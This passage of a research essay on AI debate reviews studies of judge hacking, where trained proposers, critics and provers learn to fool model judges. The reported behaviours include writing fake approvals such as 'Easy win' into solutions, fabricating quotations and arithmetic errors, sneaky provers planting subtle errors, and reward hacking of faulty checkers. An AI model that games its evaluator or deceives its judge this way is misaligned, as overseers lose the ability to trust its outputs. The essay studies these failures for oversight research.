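| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic produced a gain of two percentage points, which closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. These results come from only three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the correct answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

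The difference after the peak matters more in practice. Without a critic, accuracy declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. This is more useful than a brief peak on a task with no answer key, where nobody would know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues measured judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The coefficient can be written as √(p(1 − p)) × J/σ, so for a given share p of right answers it is proportional to the learning signal in Rad and colleagues' theory. In the earlier example, the coefficient falls from 0.39 to 0.27. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, it declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

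### What each role learned

Without a critic, the proposer exploited the judge. It used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and wrote imaginary comments from the judge or an opponent into its own solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these fake comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

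In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the letters left after lunch. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 is always the first one typed after lunch. The correct number is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. The proposer added invented approvals and the remark "Easy win" to its answer, and the judge accepted it.

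A trained critic largely removed these tricks, although the proposer still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to complain about harmless ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but the reward overrode the instruction, and it ended up rarely confirming them and behaving the same way as critics with a more adversarial prompt.

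The critic's bluffs did not always work. When the proposer correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence, the critic objected that the proposer had contradicted itself in a special case. The judge reworked the algebra and rejected the objection. This judge could check many solutions itself, which limited how far the critic could lower the acceptance rate.

Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed when the critic had no word limit and won almost every debate by writing at length. With a 150-word limit, the critic was more aggressive than at lower limits and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. A critic can therefore win more often than it should without ruining the training, unless its advantage becomes too large.

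The researchers also tried a competition without a critic, showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one the judge preferred. Both came from the same model, so neither had easier access to style, but the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when its solutions appeared alone. Equal access keeps style from favoring either side on average, but within each pair, the solution with more of the style the judge likes is more likely to earn the reward, so training still teaches style. A critic gives the judge reasons to doubt a solution, which a rival solution does not necessarily do.

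Persuasion may also be easier to learn than problem solving. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them. They suggest that a debater may be able to exploit one weakness in a judge on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### A weaker judge and a bluffing critic

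Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than fifty words. The judge could no longer solve most problems itself, so it had to rely on what the debaters told it.

The critic responded by deceiving more brazenly. It routinely made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold type or capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. Even so, the judge correlated better with the truth and the proposer was more accurate with this critic than with none.

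Letting the proposer reply to the critique improved both measures further. The proposer also used capitals and accusations in its replies, but the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did when there was no reply. With replies, the weakened judge produced a proposer almost as accurate as the one the standard judge produced without them. In preliminary runs, adding replies did not help the standard judge.

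A dishonest critic doesn't necessarily stop the proposer from learning. In another experiment with the weakened judge, both debaters had instructions to mislead it. The proposer soon stopped following them and solved the problems correctly, since that was the easier way to win. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept accepting them. The judge's correlation with the truth was lower than under ordinary instructions, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same.

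This fits the theory, in which a smaller positive gap slows learning without changing its direction. It also fits the researchers' impression that how fast the judge's correlation declines may matter more than its starting value, although they add that a lower starting value does slow training. However, telling a model to mislead is a mild test, because a model that has learned a habit of deception might not drop it so easily.

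### Paying the critic for the truth

An obvious response is to reward the critic only when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with solutions from a model they did not train, using the answer key to calculate the reward. The critic now had to support right solutions and refute wrong ones.

Its reward rose only slowly. In a separate run, the researchers rewarded the same model only for labeling each solution right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. So it could recognize correct solutions but struggled to make the judge agree. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear learning signal, or too unlikely to change its initial assessment.

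The two rewards are not directly comparable, because one depends on the critic's verdict and the other on the judge's. Still, the result bears on the central hope that a truth is easier to convey than a lie. Even when the critic knew that a solution was wrong, that was not enough to get the judge to reject it. The critic in an ordinary debate has an easier task, because it needs only a rejection and can get one by pointing out a real error or exploiting a weakness in the judge.

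In preliminary runs, frozen critics, which were not trained against the proposer, did no better than no critic. The critic apparently has to adapt to the proposer to keep it honest, but the training that lets it adapt also teaches it to exploit the judge.

### When the gap closes or reverses

Suppose the model is right in 70% of attempts and the judge again starts by accepting 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Assume also that style shifts the margin of every answer by the same amount, toward acceptance when the proposer exploits the judge and toward rejection when the critic does. The last column below shows how often eight attempts at one problem all get the same verdict. When they do, the proposer learns nothing from them, because no attempt does better than another.

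| Effect of style on the margin | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Gap | Judge accuracy | All eight alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 toward acceptance | 99% | 93% | 6 points | 71% | 79% |
| None | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 74% | 5% |
| 1 toward rejection | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 66% | 1% |
| 2 toward rejection | 35% | 8% | 27 points | 52% | 8% |
| 4 toward rejection | 7% | 1% | 6 points | 34% | 66% |

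The judge's accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the gap. When the proposer exploits the judge, her accuracy drops by only three points, but the gap nearly disappears. When the critic lowers every margin by 1, the gap hardly changes, even though the judge makes noticeably more errors. The gap is largest when acceptance is neither very common nor very rare, so a critic and a proposer with similar access to style help keep the judge in the range where her verdicts are most informative.

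A style that moves every answer's margin equally can nearly close the gap between right and wrong answers but never reverse it. Right answers start with a lead of 1.79 over wrong ones on the formula's scale, so the judge will accept wrong answers more often only if the critic's style lowers the margin of right answers by more than 1.79 beyond what it takes off wrong ones. If it lowered the margin of right answers by 3 and that of wrong answers by 1, for example, the judge would accept 17% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

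This could happen if right answers gave the critic more to attack. A full solution to a hard problem has many steps that the critic can call incomplete, while a short wrong answer may have few. The opposite is also plausible, since a wrong solution contains a real error for the critic to find. None of the published results shows which effect would be stronger as critics become more persuasive.

Accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without word limits. This is hard to explain only by right and wrong answers receiving equal rewards, which would stop accuracy from rising but not make it fall. Wrong answers may have started to receive higher rewards than right ones. Or training the critic may have interfered with the proposer, since both used the same model weights.

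Like a judge's initial error rate, the average gap at the start of training can mislead. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training small models on sums of decimal numbers and building specific errors into the checker that gave the rewards.

Wrongful rejections usually did little lasting harm. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and another model learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with an accurate checker. By analogy, a proposer facing a critic that attacks skipped steps might learn to write out every step.

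That escape is possible only if a correct answer can still win. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model has nothing to learn from in a subject where the checker rejects every answer. Similarly, a critic that could discredit any geometry solution would stop the proposer from improving at geometry, even if the average gap across all subjects still looked good.

Wrongful acceptances were more dangerous. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly," the model added the word to mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python," the reward reinforced a whole way of answering, in which the model wrote imitation computer code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

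The number of errors a checker made at the start did not predict how much damage it did. A checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one made accuracy level off early. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. In a debate, the corresponding danger is a kind of wrong answer that the critic rarely manages to discredit. Such answers may be too rare before training to affect the gap, but the proposer has an incentive to produce more of them.

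## Rules and judges that restore equal access

In the cost model, a remedy can change how much style each side adds (x), each side's cost of adding it (k_T and k_F), how much the judge likes style (β), or how good the true side's case looks without it (d). Most remedies improve one of these but worsen another.

### Length caps

A cap limits x directly. In the earlier example, β = 1, d = 0.8, k_T = 1 and k_F = 0.2, and one unit of style corresponds to 200 words.

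| Most padding allowed | True side adds | False side adds | True side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50 words | 248 words | 45% |
| 200 words (x = 1) | 50 words | 200 words | 51% |
| 100 words (x = 0.5) | 47 words | 100 words | 63% |
| 40 words (x = 0.2) | 40 words | 40 words | 69% |

The 100-word cap restrains only the false side. With a 40-word cap, both sides reach the limit, so the effects of their padding cancel out and the true side does as well as it would with a judge who didn't care about length. Padding is still easier for the false side, but the lower cap keeps it from using this advantage.

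Penalizing padding works in a similar way. If every 100 words of padding lowered a side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the false side would add about 20 words and the true side about 4, and the true side would win 67% of the time.

A real word limit applies to evidence as well as padding, so a tight one may also reduce the substance margin, d. Tightening the cap from 100 words to 40 raises the true side's margin from 0.53 to 0.8 if d stays the same. If d fell by more than a third, the true side would be better off with the looser cap.

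Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players. They told players to keep to a word limit and penalized them more the further they exceeded it. They warn that a short critique may not explain a subtle error, even where a longer explanation would have helped the judge.

Their own runs show little sign of this drawback, since peak accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. But competition math may be unusually well suited to short critiques. In the problem about the secretary's letters, one sentence is enough to point out that she may have typed letter 9 before lunch. An error that shows up only when the reader compares distant parts of a long report would take more words to explain. The critic could also reason privately at any length, so the limit made errors harder to explain but not harder to find.

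Restrictions on format can also backfire. In runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without this rule, perhaps because the model focused on the format instead of the math.

A word limit also doesn't restrict other style features. Limited to 150 words, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language. A program could remove bold type and capitals before the judge reads the text, and little would be lost because neither is evidence. Statements of confidence are harder to handle. Deleting them all would keep a debater that falsely claims to be certain from gaining an advantage over one that is 70% sure, but it would also remove an honest debater's useful warning that it might be wrong.

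### Why swapping seats does not help

Experimenters often run a debate twice with the speaking order reversed and average the results. This removes advantages that come from the speaking order, such as speaking last, but not advantages that come from the answer a debater defends.

Suppose the true side's margin is d before two adjustments: speaking last adds a to a debater's margin, and style, which is easier for the false side to use, adds b to that side's margin. The true side's margin is then d + a − b when it speaks last and d − a − b when it speaks first. Averaging the two gives d − b, which removes the advantage of speaking last but leaves the false side's style advantage. With d = 0.8, a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the true side wins 58% of the time when it speaks last and 33% when it speaks first, or about 46% overall. It would win 45% if speaking order had no effect.

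Having each AI argue both answers has the same limitation. It corrects for one AI being the better debater, which is useful because judges do badly when debaters are mismatched. But it is still easier for whichever AI defends the false answer to use the style the judge favors.

In the proposer–critic form, the advantage comes with the role, and the same model often already plays both roles. The order of speeches still matters. The experimenters suggest having both sides give their final statements simultaneously to prevent the Qwen critic's last-minute attacks, although the critic could still attack every solution.

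### Extra rounds

A reply gives the proposer a chance to expose a false criticism. In the model, this lowers the critic's expected gain from bluffing, as long as the judge recognizes a good reply.

Arcadia Alignment tested extra rounds in 2026 using best-of-N selection. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker judge model scored every exchange. The researchers used the scores to calculate which solution would win if the proposer, the critic or both picked their best options from a given number of drafts, and how often that solution was correct. The 28 questions came from sets of programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean.

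Without a critic, harder selection made the proposer win more often but be right less often on the programming problems, which is a sign of judge hacking. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic countered the judge hacking on programming and Lean. Adding a rebuttal as well raised accuracy further on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on Lean.

Extra rounds also use more computation, so the researchers tried giving the proposer an equal amount of extra thinking instead. Debate still worked better for programming and puzzles, but extra thinking worked better for Lean.

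Picking the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made essentially no difference to accuracy. Arcadia Alignment treats this result as inconclusive because the estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, and the noise could have hidden a small effect in either direction. The critics also had their private reasoning turned off. They often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them.

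If the result holds, leaving the critic unoptimized is one way to limit its access to style. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic was no better than having no critic. The two results may be compatible, because training lets a proposer learn what a fixed critic tends to miss, and best-of-N selection does not.

Rebuttals may also matter more when debaters are trained on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that when debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. Those debaters weren't trained to win, so their critics may have made few bluffs to rebut. In the DeepMind runs, the critic learned to invent quotations, and replies helped the weakened judge.

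### A judge who checks instead of listening

In the same study, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five debater-judge pairs on programming problems and visual puzzles. On a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

The researchers reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself or only summarized what it had been told.

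| Judge | Verdicts with checking, no critic | Verdicts with checking, critic present | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% | No |

The critic made the two weakest checkers check even less. They reported its objection as testimony instead of testing it, which they could have done. A confident critic can easily sway a judge like this, because the judge has little besides the critic's manner to base a decision on.

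Checking should lower β and make lies easier to expose. The study cannot isolate its effect, because the two judges that stopped checking also had critics no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. With only five pairs, either fact could explain the result. The judge's instructions also matter, since a simpler prompt improved the consultancy results for one pair and cut debate's lead from 14.0 points to 7.3.

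*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a setting with a single AI in which the person relies entirely on checks. The person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of them, however eloquently the AI argues. If each check lets a false claim through at most one time in ten, regardless of what happened earlier, a false claim passes three checks at most one time in a thousand.

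This would bring β close to zero, but somebody has to find suitable checks and establish how often they fail. The limit on failures must include checks that people carry out incorrectly, and it must hold even when the AI's earlier answers influence which questions the person asks next. The bakery owner could check the thermostat reading this way, since the log either contains it or doesn't, but no single entry shows why the bread was flat.

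### Making criticism costly

To protect correct solutions, the experimenters who trained the Qwen critic suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a criticism was baseless. They don't know whether this would work or just push critics toward subtler tricks.

Ideally, such a fine would penalize attacks on right answers but not attacks on wrong ones. Suppose an attack raises the chance of rejection by 50 percentage points whether the answer is right or wrong. If the judge catches half of all baseless attacks, a fine larger than the reward for winning makes them unprofitable. If she also mistakes one sound criticism in ten for a baseless one, sound criticism is still worthwhile as long as the fine is less than five times the reward.

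This range of fines is wide, but the judge whose errors made a fine necessary would also decide when to impose it, so proposers would learn to call every criticism baseless. If they persuaded the judge to fine 40% of sound criticisms, the upper limit on the fine would fall to 1.25, and anything above that would silence honest critics.

Another remedy is to make the critic name a rival answer, so that it has something to defend. This rule also puts an honest critic at a disadvantage when it can see that a proof fails but doesn't know the correct result.

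An image experiment posted online in August 2026 compared three versions of the rule in a more elaborate form of the 2018 game with handwritten digits. The judge was again a small image classifier that saw only four of a picture's 36 squares. One program named what the picture showed, then it and an opponent chose which squares to reveal. Neither could misreport a square. The table gives the accuracy of judges that learned during the game and did not see which digits the programs had named.

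| What the opponent had to do | Two squares per turn | One square per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Only attack the first program's answer | 92.3% | 85.2% |
| Name its own answer before the squares | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| Name its own answer after the squares | 87.8% | 81.4% |

When the opponent had to name an answer early, it often named the same answer as the other program. The contest was then a tie whatever the judge saw, so neither program gained by choosing informative squares. The judge did about as well as with random squares. Naming the answer at the end mostly fixed this. When the judge could see the named answers, all three rules gave nearly the same accuracy.

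The duty to name an answer therefore brought no clear benefit here. But the programs couldn't lie about a square, so the opponent had little opportunity for the bluffing that the duty is meant to discourage. Kenton and colleagues tried to protect good solutions more gently by allowing draws, but in preliminary runs this worked no better than having no critic.

### Judges that learn from the debates

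All these rules leave the judge's bias, β, unchanged, but training the judge changes it. If the false side usually gives the longer speech once the debaters are trained, a judge that learns from those debates can stop rewarding length or even start to penalize it. Padding would then hurt whoever used it, so being able to pad more easily would be no advantage.

This might not last. Once both sides stop padding, length no longer predicts anything, and a judge that keeps learning only from new debates may stop discounting long speeches. Padding would then help debaters win again. Keeping old debates in the judge's training data should reduce this risk.

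The image experiment compared frozen and trained judges. The frozen judge had learned from randomly chosen squares. Each program chose at random among its top-ranked moves, and the experimenter set the optimization pressure by changing how many moves it could choose from, ranging from all possible moves (no pressure) to only the best one (full pressure). The table shows how often the first program named the right class. On the altered pictures, a simple linear classifier could do no better than chance.

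| Pictures | No pressure | Consultancy, full pressure | Debate, full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

In consultancy, a single program searched for the rare squares that fooled the judge, and accuracy fell as the search became more thorough. In debate, accuracy stayed roughly flat because the opponent kept the first program away from most of those squares. But debate was rarely much more accurate than the setup with no pressure, where the first program named the class the judge favored on average across all possible sets of four squares.

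With trained judges, consultancy did about as well as debate. On the digits, it reached 94.4% when the judge could see the named answer, compared with 93.3% to 94.1% for debates with two squares per turn. The experimenter concludes that the opponent had mainly been protecting a faulty judge, and had little to add once training had corrected the judge's faults.

This may not carry over to arguments in words. Random squares from a picture of a shoe usually look like part of a shoe, but random lines from a bakery log may contain no information about the bread. An opponent that can explain what a line means could help even a well-trained judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about Arnesen and colleagues' work, reports that even with a trained and calibrated judge, debate was the only method in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

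Training a judge can also fail without obvious warning. In another version of the image experiment, judges learned to rate whether the first program's answer was correct instead of identifying the picture themselves. Their training error fell steadily, but in ten of thirteen cases the first program ended up naming the right class about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

### Training a judge against a deliberate deceiver

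In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), OpenAI had already trained a judge repeatedly against an opponent rewarded for fooling it. The experiment used grade-school math problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions for a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when its role was "helpful" and with incorrect solutions when its role was "sneaky".

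The training went in rounds:

1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in both roles against this verifier, on a separate set of problems.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again.

The smaller verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. To test them, the researchers trained new sneaky provers with three reward schemes. When the verifier's original training had used a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. When it had used a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round four. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes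 too easily.

Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work as training went on. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, whose errors had become subtler, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

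One of their failed reward schemes gave a fixed low reward to any solution that didn't fit the prover's role. Verifiers trained under it didn't steadily become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed distinct styles, so a verifier could tell them apart without checking the math. It would then have learned which style to distrust but nothing about which solutions were correct, and a sneaky prover could beat it by copying the helpful prover's style. The better scheme avoided this by penalizing any solution that was less convincing than average, whichever role had produced it.

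### Why training a judge needs known answers

A judge can learn that long speeches are usually false only if someone tells it which speeches were false. Kirchner and colleagues needed the correct answers both to train the verifier and to reward the two provers. Without them, a judge can learn only from its own verdicts or those of another judge with similar preferences. Zhou found that when a judge is asked whether an answer is right, it rates how plausible the answer looks. The errors found through self-play training also transferred to other judges, so they did not depend solely on one judge's inner workings.

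But as Kenton and colleagues point out, a task with an answer key doesn't need a judge. A trained judge is useful only if what it learns on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them, which may not happen. Suppose that false speeches are usually longer on the training questions, and the judge learns to subtract 0.5 from a side's margin for every extra hundred words. If the right answers to the hard questions need long explanations, a true side that writes 200 words more than its opponent loses a full point. With d = 0.8, its chance of winning drops from 69% to 45%.

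Expert opinion can sometimes take the place of an answer key. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an August 2026 post, describes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on experts' ratings of critiques to judge arguments in subjects such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. Before training, the model gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the AI-written critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, but to only 10% of equally poor human-written ones. After training, it gave no critique in either group a score that high.

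The original model may have rated fluent or confident writing too highly, but the comparison overstates this weakness because AI judges had, to some extent, already helped to select the AI-written critiques. The improvement held for reworded critiques, so the model hadn't merely memorized their phrasing. It took only a few hundred rated critiques, and longer training increased it. But nobody has yet trained debaters against this judge, and the researchers expect reward hacking to be a major problem when someone does.

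Using several judges does not require known answers. Carro and colleagues propose debates with more than one judge and note that there has been little empirical work on them. A panel helps if its members have different biases. If one judge has a bias of 1 toward length and another has a bias of −0.6, averaging their margins leaves a bias of 0.2, but if both have a bias of 1, averaging does not reduce it. The debaters trained by Arnesen and colleagues were about as successful with a judge they had never met as with their own, which suggests that AI judges share many of their biases.

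### Letting one side overturn the judge

Irving's 2025 post from UK AISI proposes a rule for errors that nobody can locate. It assumes the debate breaks a large question into many small ones for the judge to answer, and that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions.

Before the debate, the critic chooses a test that flags at most a fraction ε of questions. Whenever the judge answers a flagged question, the critic may replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the proposer can win in equilibrium only if it has an argument that survives errors on any set of questions that such a test could flag.

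The rule changes which victories count, without changing β or the costs. A proposer can no longer win by steering the debate toward a few questions that the judge gets wrong, but some true answers also become impossible to defend. In an extreme example from a comment on the post, the judge always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. To keep the proposer from using this knowledge about one particular program, the critic only has to flag the questions about that program, which are a tiny fraction of all possible questions.

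It is also hard to choose which set of questions ε should be a fraction of, and Irving leaves this choice open. Suppose strange questions make up 0.5% of the questions people normally face but 90% of those in trained debates, and ε is 1%. If the limit applies to the questions people normally face, the critic can flag every strange one and overturn 90% of the judge's answers in the debates, so the proposer can hardly win. If it applies to the questions in the debates, the critic can overturn only 1% of the answers, which is far too few if the judge gets most of the strange ones wrong.

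The size of ε is unsettled too. Irving suggests either checking the judge against better-resourced experts or raising ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. Irving admits that the second method "isn't amazing." It sets ε by how much interference the proposer can tolerate, which may have little to do with how often the judge is wrong.

The critic's test would also be too large to write down. Irving suggests using a saved copy of the critic that decides whether to flag each question and is reset after every answer. Sampling questions would show whether it flags too many. But the copy would have to work out its whole strategy before the debate began, and Irving doesn't know how to let it do this gradually.

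The debate format of Li, Xun and colleagues gives a guarantee that holds in the worst case, not just on average, for problems with arguments that don't depend on a few of the judge's answers. It also makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does.

Neither approach is designed for the bakery owner's kind of error, a preference for long and confident speech. Irving's rule works when the judge makes mistakes on only a small share of questions, but this preference can affect any question on which the evidence is close. If it changed her answer to one question in five, ε would have to be at least 20%, and few true answers have an argument that could survive a critic allowed to change that many of her answers.
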